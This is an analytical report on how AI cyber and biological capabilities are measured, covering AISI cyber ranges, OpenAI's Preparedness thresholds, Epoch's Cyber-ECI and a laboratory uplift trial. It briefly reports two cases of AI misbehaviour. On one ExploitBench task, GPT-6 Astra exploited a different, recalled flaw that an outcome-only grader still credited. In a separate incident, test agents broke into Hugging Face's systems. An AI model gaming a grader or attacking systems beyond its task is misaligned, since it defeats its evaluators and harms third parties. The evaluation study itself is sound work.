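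The comparison also depends on AISI's choice to give each model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts would make up for a low success rate if failures had no consequences, but not for a step that the model can never complete.

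### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Ten runs also give little information about which of two strong models is better. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's expert-level narrow tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The order was reversed on The Last Ones, where a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If both models had the same chance of success on the range, a gap at least this large would still occur about 37% of the time, so the reversal is only weak evidence that the two tests measure different abilities.

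Newer models have solved Zero Energy, a harder range than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes The Last Ones as an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network". Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately plant any route through it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that Zero Energy's network design had gone through a security review.

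Removing the planted route improves the test's content validity. In The Last Ones, a model can succeed only by finding the route the designers planted, and it can assume that one exists, whereas real attackers don't know in advance whether there is a route to find.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. It also reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the model would do on the intended version.

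Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 11 or 12 successes and none. But a range that one model always completes and another never does is a poor measure of how far apart they are. The success rate on Zero Energy went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, to the maximum with GPT-6 Astra, released that September. The range is already saturated by success rate, although time and cost may still separate the strongest models.

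### OpenAI's definition and its three tests

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" level for cyber capability based on the harm OpenAI wants to prevent. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025), a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

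OpenAI then looked at past incidents in which attackers caused severe harm by either of these routes, and concluded that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. This is component measurement with a stated reason for choosing the components, but the reason is hard to check because OpenAI doesn't list the incidents. Human attackers may also need a different mix of skills from an AI system that can cheaply run many copies of itself.

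OpenAI used three tests to cover these skills.

| Test | What it adds | When a model gets credit | Main limits, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Finding and exploiting flaws | It succeeds within 12 attempts | Isolated skills and planned routes |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | It succeeds in a single attempt, averaged over three runs | Only web applications |
| Cyber ranges | Combining steps into a complete operation | It succeeds at least once in 16 attempts | No strong defences, and less clutter than in a real network |

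The capture-the-flag tasks come from professional-level public competitions. CVE-Bench uses real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges without giving the model the source code or a description of the flaw. In the cyber ranges, the model has to make its own plan for reaching an abstract goal and then link several exploits together.

The scoring rules differ so much that the percentages aren't comparable. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts at every task, and the attempts are independent, it would score about 10% under CVE-Bench's rule, 72% if it needs one success in 12 attempts and 81% if it needs one in 16. A high score on the ranges therefore shows that a model can sometimes complete most of the attacks, but not that it can do so reliably.

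This leaves a gap in content validity. OpenAI describes severe attacks as requiring consistency, but only CVE-Bench tests for it, and it uses web flaws that OpenAI's experts consider relatively straightforward. A model could exploit those flaws very consistently and still succeed in only one of every 16 complete attacks.

#### When the three tests disagree

GPT-5.2-Codex, the model in the December card, did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on the capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench. OpenAI attributes this partly to the model's ability to keep working after it fills its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. But the new model passed 8 of the 11 range scenarios, one fewer than the older model.

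The new model failed two scenarios that the older model had solved and passed one that no model had solved before, although by a route the designers hadn't intended. Differences of one or two scenarios can easily be due to chance, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt still fails all 16 attempts about 19% of the time. These results therefore don't show that the new model was worse at complete attacks.

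OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3-Codex each passed 10 of 13 scenarios, but not the same 10. GPT-5.5 Instant failed a basic scenario and passed an expanded version of it. A model that can do the harder version presumably has the skills for the easier one, so bad luck or a quirk of the setup explains the failure better than a missing skill does.

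GPT-5.2-Codex did better on separate skills than on complete attacks when Irregular, a security company, tested it for OpenAI. In short challenges, the model succeeded in 79% of attempts at attacking networks, 80% at finding and exploiting flaws, and 49% at evading detection. If a longer scenario had needed just one success of each kind, and these were independent, the model would have succeeded about 31% of the time. It solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. That test also requires a model to choose between branches of a plan and recover from unexpected events, which the short challenges probably test much less.

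### Requiring every test or taking the average

OpenAI says that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. Averaging the three scores would often give a different result from requiring a high score on each test. The table shows three invented models, with a pass mark of 70% on each test.

| Invented model | Finding flaws | Complete attacks | Consistency | Average | Passes every test? |
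|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 35% | 75% | No |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | Yes |
| C | 90% | 70% | 65% | 75% | No |

All three have the same average, which is above the pass mark, but only B passes every test. The better rule depends on whether a strength in one skill can make up for a weakness in another. If a severe attack requires all three skills, an average overrates A, just as it would overrate a model with one very weak area on RepliBench. (Epoch AI's combined cyber score allows this kind of compensation, because it puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.)

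Sometimes a strength compensates for a weakness. An attacker could make up for a cheap model's poor consistency by running it many times, if nobody notices the failures. A may then be more dangerous than B, and the rule that requires passing every test would wrongly put A below the threshold.

The rule is also sensitive to noise. C fails only because it is five points short on consistency. If the consistency test had 34 challenges, as OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench did, the standard error of a 65% score would be about eight points, so C's true consistency may well meet the pass mark. Each additional required test makes a capable model more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 73% chance of passing all of them.

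For a safety policy, underestimating a model in this way is worse than overestimating it. A developer that counts a model as capable only if it passes every test can reduce the risk of underestimating it by setting low pass marks, or by testing further when the model narrowly fails.

OpenAI uses discretion when it applies the rule. It didn't publish pass marks for the three tests in the December card. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership reviewed the results alongside other information and decided that GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't consistent enough to be High. A few months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High, even though it had failed three range scenarios, because its results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Whether a model "excels" on a test seems to be a judgement that may depend on the other evidence.

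This lets the company correct for a faulty test, which a fixed formula wouldn't allow. But outsiders can't work out from the scores alone whether a model should be rated High, so they can't easily tell whether the company applied the same standard to two models.

### The Critical level

The Preparedness Framework has a higher level, "Critical", and OpenAI combines the evidence for it differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two conditions, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It meets the second if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on well-defended targets.

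In principle, a model could therefore meet the definition of Critical by being extremely good at exploits, without excelling on the ranges that OpenAI required for High. This makes sense if that one skill is dangerous enough by itself, for example because human attackers could supply the other skills.

OpenAI's ratings rose quickly. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical, because it couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it strengthened its safeguards while gathering more evidence. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave that model the first Critical rating. In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places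 GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

By September, the capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench were saturated, and OpenAI retired them. The security company MindFort reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 96.7% on the capture-the-flag tasks. The automated tests that replaced them focus on finding flaws, writing exploits and analysing programs without their source code.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
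|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Analysing programs without source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploiting software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Completing long attacks, at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

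GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, where models write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs websites' code. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated this score. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead. The scoring program gave full credit because it checked only the outcome. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. On this version, GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

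OpenAI also had its own experts test GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a lab. The experts could intervene for safety but couldn't offer ideas. The model broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. On the operating system, the model went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

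These assessments are much closer to OpenAI's definition than any benchmark score, because the targets were real products and the flaws were new. But they cover only two targets, and the definition refers to "many" systems. Irregular's results partly fill this gap, since GPT-6 Astra found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

But one of Irregular's conclusions seems to conflict with OpenAI's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that the model couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI reports that the model successfully attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and the definition matters because both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical involve hardened systems. The results could also differ because OpenAI let the model use up to 64 helper agents and work for more than a day.

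### What the tests leave out

AISI says its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has stronger controls, but no security team was watching the network. OpenAI says its own ranges have similar limits and contain less irrelevant material than a network people have used for years, which makes the best route easier to spot. OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks also leave out deceiving people, disguising an attack as normal activity and adapting to an opponent.

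OpenAI did add some defences in 2026. In one scenario in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, the network temporarily locks out a model that triggers too many defensive measures at once. GPT-5.5 passed this scenario, while GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant failed. A single scenario is limited evidence, but the outcome fits Irregular's results on evading detection.

| Irregular's short challenges, average success | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
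|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 79% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 49% | 51% | 52% |
| Average of the three | 69% | 77% | 84% |

The models barely improved at evasion, even though their average score rose steadily. (The figures for GPT-5.2-Codex come from an earlier report, which may not have used identical challenges.) Success against an undefended network may depend mostly on the two skills that have reached 100%, but evasion probably matters much more when a network has an alert security team. A model that completes Zero Energy in every run might therefore do much worse if someone were trying to stop it.

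A failure on a range is easier to interpret. If evaluators have tried hard to bring out a model's full ability and it still can't complete an attack without defenders present, it is unlikely to complete a similar attack by itself against active defenders. It could still help a skilled person with some of the steps.

How much repeated attempts matter also depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker who targets a single bank may get only one chance, because a failed attempt could alert the bank. For that attacker, a model that passes a scenario once in 16 attempts has come close to failing it. A criminal group that targets thousands of small companies can accept a low success rate and may rarely encounter a security team. OpenAI's rule for scoring its ranges suits the criminal group much better.

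Both evaluators also want to know what a model could do without restrictions, so their results don't describe what ordinary users can get it to do. AISI disabled the safeguards against cyber misuse when it tested the Astra models on Zero Energy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards training, refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

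A model rated below Critical may still be able to break into a real company. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cyber test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI hadn't yet rated any model Critical, and it says that GPT-6 Astra wasn't involved. The agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, which OpenAI believes would have prevented the attack. A rating below Critical means only that OpenAI hasn't found the model able to do what its definition of Critical describes, against targets that it considers hardened.

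## Epoch AI's cyber index: many benchmarks combined into one number

Epoch AI combines scores from many organisations' benchmarks, including AISI's and OpenAI's, into one number for each model. AISI instead reports its cyber results side by side, and OpenAI judges the results of several tests against a written threshold. Epoch AI's number makes models easy to compare, but it depends on which benchmarks exist and on several decisions about how to treat their scores.

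### Placing models that took different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's measure of general ability. In June 2026, Epoch calculated it from 41 benchmarks. Few models have scores on most of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, included 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing.

The method uses the logistic formula, in which a model's expected score depends on the difference between its ability and the test's difficulty. A program estimates the unknown abilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. This works because some models have scores on several of the same tests, as in this invented example.

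| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not tested |
| Model B | 50% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

If both tests have a slope of 1, A and C are each one unit above B, so they are equally able even though they have no test in common.

The comparison depends on B's scores being sound. Suppose B had seen the easy test's questions in training and scored 73% instead of 50%. A would look level with B and one unit below C, though neither A nor C had changed. One bad score distorts the comparison much less when each model has many scores. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a general score.

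Only differences between scores matter, so Epoch chose the scale freely, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

A benchmark affects a model's estimate most where the benchmark's curve is steep, and has little effect when the model scores near 0% or 100%. Its influence also depends on how its makers divide their tasks. The Rosetta Stone paper points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, even though the answers are the same.

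### What went into the Cyber-ECI

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies a modified version of this method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which fall roughly into four groups.

| Kind of test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | AISI's suites, Cybench, InterCode-CTF, OpenAI's tasks |
| Real flaws in software | CVE-Bench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-Bench |
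| Complete attacks | AISI's ranges, OpenAI's ranges, CyScenarioBench |
| Other | XBOW-Web, NL2Bash, CTI-REALM |

For its general index, Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It was less strict for the cyber index, presumably because there are fewer cyber benchmarks. In NL2Bash, models only have to turn plain English into computer commands. XBOW-Web is a security company's private test, and Epoch read the results for six models off a chart and could not confirm further details. CTI-REALM tests defence by having models write rules for detecting attacks. If attack and defence depend on the same ability, including CTI-REALM does no harm, but someone worried only about attacks might reasonably leave it out.

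Epoch also had to leave out some useful evidence. Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's ranges, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. But Epoch scores the ranges by the average number of steps completed, which AISI hadn't published for this result.

AISI's capture-the-flag tasks count as four benchmarks, one for each difficulty level. According to the Rosetta Stone paper's argument, this gives them more weight than they would have as a single benchmark, though the easier levels probably have little effect on the strongest models' scores.

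The benchmarks also allow different numbers of attempts. Many count only success on the first attempt, while SCONE-Bench allows 8 and OpenAI's ranges allow 16. In the logistic formula, extra attempts only lower a test's difficulty, which is fine if models are about equally consistent. If they aren't, two models with the same Cyber-ECI could differ a lot in how reliably they complete an attack.

#### Impossible tasks and saturated tests

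ExploitGym tests whether models can use each of 898 real flaws to run code of their choice. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this, however skilled the attacker is, so Epoch treats exploiting 65% of them, or about 584, as a perfect score. A model that exploits 292 flaws gets 50% instead of 32.5%.

The choice of limit matters more as models approach it. A raw score of 55% becomes 79% with a limit of 70%, 85% with a limit of 65%, and 92% with a limit of 60%. With a slope of 1, these adjusted scores put the model 1.3, 1.7 and 2.4 units above the test's difficulty. Epoch found that its results weren't sensitive to the choice of limit as long as it was at least 50%, probably because no model was close to the limit yet.

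CyberGym is more of a problem. Models are given descriptions of 1,507 past flaws and must write input that uses each flaw to crash the program. Epoch set the limit at 95% because about 5% of the descriptions were too vague. It suspects even 95% is too high, since the instructions don't make it very clear that crashes from other flaws don't count. Anthropic reported that the best models crash the program more than 95% of the time when any flaw counts.

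Suppose the real limit were 88%. A perfect model would get 88/95, or about 93%, and the formula would treat the missing 7% as a lack of ability. The test would then slightly lower the estimates for the best models.

Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated but keeps it in the index, whereas Desai and colleagues excluded saturated benchmarks from their comparison. Keeping them makes sense here because they still separate weaker models and connect old models to new ones. The danger is a score based only on saturated tests. In June, Epoch required only two benchmarks in a domain for a domain score. It now requires at least two on which the model scores between 5% and 95%.

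### Was Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5?

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. The company described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on various cyber benchmarks.

On the Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench, a set of flawed financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

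Both intervals exclude zero, so each model was fairly clearly ahead of trend. The intervals are weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5. If the two errors were independent and roughly normal, the four-month difference would have a standard error of about 3.3 months. But the errors aren't independent, because both figures use the same trend line, and uncertainty about that line mostly cancels in the comparison. Epoch has since changed its statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

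Epoch gives two reasons why earlier comparisons had found the models level. The first is that people had tested two versions of Mythos Preview. Some results came from an early checkpoint, a copy saved during development, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing's participants received in April was much stronger. In AISI's own tests, too, a newer checkpoint did better than the first one it had received and became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges.

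The second reason is saturation. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the top of many of the tests that people first used to compare them. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out later and left more room for higher scores. The critics' results were accurate, but they were for a different version of the model or came from tests that could no longer distinguish the two models. So the critics and Epoch could reach different conclusions even if they agreed on what cyber capability is.

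### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch limits its conclusion to one part of cyber capability. An attacker who doesn't already know of a weakness needs both vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, such as a line of code that lets an attacker corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into an attack, for example by working out the input that makes the program run the attacker's code.

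Most of the index's benchmarks measure exploit development. According to Epoch, no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code. SCONE-Bench requires models to find flaws, but Mythos Preview had exploited every flaw tested. The closest alternative was a private Anthropic benchmark on which models find a flaw and then exploit it as far as they can, with a crash as the minimum result. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 61.5% of the time. A model could improve on this benchmark by getting better at either finding flaws or exploiting them.

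This is a gap in content validity, and adding more exploit benchmarks wouldn't close it. If a model became twice as good at finding flaws but no better at exploiting them, its score on the index would hardly change.

Exploit development is dangerous enough to measure separately, because attackers can sometimes skip finding the flaw themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model started from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't reached users yet, and each fix showed where the flaw was. It wrote working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

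#### The rise in reported flaws

For discovery, Epoch used evidence from outside benchmarks. It counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations using Mythos Preview had entered in the public CVE system, which tracks known vulnerabilities. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It will probably rise further, since flaws often enter the system some time after discovery.

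This is weaker criterion evidence than it looks, because spending also rose. Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. The number of flaws an organisation finds depends on how much it searches and how many flaws each dollar of searching turns up. Searching 3.6 times as much with an older model could have produced the same increase if the extra searching had been as productive as before. It probably wouldn't have been, because the easiest flaws run out first, so an older model would have needed an even larger budget. Without figures for how much the organisations searched before and after April, we can't tell from the rise how much better Mythos Preview is.

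Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at discovering flaws. The startup AISLE found that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is limited evidence, though, because recognising a flaw that someone has already found may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools.

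Epoch infers that earlier AI tools had found nearly everything Mythos Preview would have found. This is plausible, but curl has a problem similar to a saturated benchmark's. If few flaws are left, an excellent tool will find hardly more than a good one. The result is good evidence that the older tools were strong, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was no stronger.

Organisations in Glasswing were more impressed. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. These organisations had received free credits, and Epoch warns against treating them as neutral.

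Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at writing exploits, but that its advantage at finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain. The model can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, so it may help most by raising fewer false alarms, which would save human reviewers time. The two skills therefore partly overlap in practice, though they need separate tests. A fairly simple experiment is still missing, which is to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same unaudited programs and the same budget, and count the confirmed flaws.

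### Lyptus Research's time horizons

In 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, put results from seven cyber benchmarks on a different common scale by applying METR's time-horizon method. This method measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it, whereas Epoch infers difficulty from how well AI models do.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that ten security professionals took part in Lyptus's study. Lyptus found that the horizon, the time an expert would need for tasks that models complete half the time, had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about three hours.

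The token budget had a large effect. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran its failed tasks with ten million tokens. That is almost 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate. Some of the gain may have come from the second attempt, since a model that succeeds half the time on a task will succeed 75% of the time if it can retry each failure, even with the same token budget.

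The horizon also depends on the rest of the setup. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an earlier version of the work, from June 2025, that used five benchmarks and a single attempt per task. Its best horizon was six minutes. Going from six minutes to three hours takes five doublings, but the newer models came out only about eight months later, which is enough time for about one and a half doublings at a rate of one every five or six months. Most of the increase must therefore come from the change in method, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable.

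Lyptus's unit is much easier to understand than Epoch's points, but it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. AISI, which makes its own cyber time horizons, calls them inexact predictors because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and has little trouble with others that people find hard. Epoch's method doesn't need this assumption or any data on human times. The two scales aren't fully independent, because Epoch got its InterCode-CTF and NL2Bash scores from Lyptus's runs.

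### How far behind are open-weight models?

Both scales can also show how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch estimated this lag at six to seven months on cyber. The table compares this with other estimates.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the leading models | General ability | About 3 months |
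| Lyptus, 2026 | GLM-5 | Cyber time horizon | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leading models since January | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks and ranges | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber-ECI | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |

Epoch's October figure for the lag is larger than AISI's July estimate, but the two count differently, so the gap may not have widened. Mantell and Stewart give GLM-5.3 a Cyber-ECI of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch counts from those months to October, while AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and counting to then gives a lag of four to five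 months, well within AISI's range. Z.ai was still limiting access to selected security partners, so the lag until anyone could download the model may have been longer.

The date of the estimate matters with Epoch's way of counting, because the lag grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model appears, and then suddenly shrinks. Epoch's count is useful for knowing what attackers can download today, while AISI's is more useful for predicting when they will be able to download something as good as a new closed model.

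How models compare also depends on which tests are used. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, with a score of 84.5%, but trailed both on ExploitBench. The ExploitBench result is better evidence about the strongest models, since CyberGym is nearly saturated. Epoch cautions that some models' cyber scores come from only a few tests, so adding or removing one could noticeably change a model's score.

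Open-weight models seem to be further behind on cyber than in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, about half of Epoch's cyber figure. But this estimate used a different model, later data and different tests. Epoch's own estimate of four months for general ability uses a more similar method, but it is an average over several months, whereas the cyber figure describes one model on one date. Calculating both indices for the same open-weight models on the same day would show whether those models are further behind on cyber.

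The gap in points gives some support for this. The best closed models had a Cyber-ECI of 171 in October, 11 points above GLM-5.3. In May, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points in general ability. Epoch scales its domain indices to the level of its general index, so the comparison is reasonable but rough.

A month of lag can also represent very different numbers of points. Mythos Preview, released in April, has a Cyber-ECI of 165, so the best closed models gained 8 points between March and April and only 6 more by October. An open-weight model that repeated the 8-point gain would shorten its lag in months very little, but each further point would shorten it a lot.

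All these figures may be too low for practical purposes. Epoch notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are in real use. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capability of any open-weight model at release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. It didn't express this assessment in months.

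## Biological capability: written tests and laboratory trials

A model can carry out a whole attack in a cyber range because everything happens on computers, but most laboratory work still needs a person's hands. The main concern about biology is therefore that a model could help someone with little training do dangerous laboratory work that they couldn't do otherwise. Evaluators call this help uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than without it.

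Evaluators need two groups of people, a laboratory and several weeks to measure uplift directly. Written tests are much quicker, but they measure what the model knows and leave out the person it is supposed to help. The two kinds of evidence seemed to conflict in 2025, when models beat expert virologists on written questions but a large trial found no clear sign that models helped novices complete a series of laboratory tasks.

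### What the written tests cover

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, an organisation that assesses the biological risks of AI models. Its questions are about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it covers knowledge relevant to misuse but not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

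*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, while the leading model in the test's first results scored 43.8%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (July 2026) reports a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, one of which covers niche facts that only a handful of specialists know.

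OpenAI uses four written tests, including one with questions from SecureBio. The table shows how GPT-5.5 Instant did on them in May 2026.

| Test | What it is meant to cover | Expert baseline | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Laboratory problems, with images | 22.1% (median expert) | Above |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108 questions) | Errors in well-known published procedures | 54% (expert consensus) | Below |
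| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Obscure know-how at every stage of creating a biological threat | 80% (expert consensus) | Just above if refusals count as correct, otherwise below |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The baselines set different standards, so "better than experts" can mean quite different things even within one company's report. A model exactly as good as the median expert on every test would match the baseline on the first test and fall short of it on the last.

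The last two tests are meant to cover tacit knowledge, the know-how that people seldom write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes several kinds. Some is expert judgement that people could put into words but usually haven't, some is muscle memory, and some exists only in the coordinated work of a team.

Written tests can cover knowledge that is hard to find online. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each, describing a realistic mistake and the failure it caused. A model that answers well has some of this knowledge. Written tests can't measure muscle memory, and a model can't convey much of it in text either.

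Evaluators also have to keep replacing the tests. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that models are close to the maximum score on parts of LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA. OpenAI had already made ProtocolQA harder by removing the multiple-choice answers. In November 2026 it introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests use images chosen for scientific papers, which may be less ambiguous than what scientists see in everyday work.

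### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, led the largest laboratory trial of uplift so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

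One group of 76 participants could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. They then had eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, to work on five tasks without instructions or help from staff. Three core tasks represented the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a safer virus that can't replicate by itself. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

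The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) achieved it. The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people with models had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

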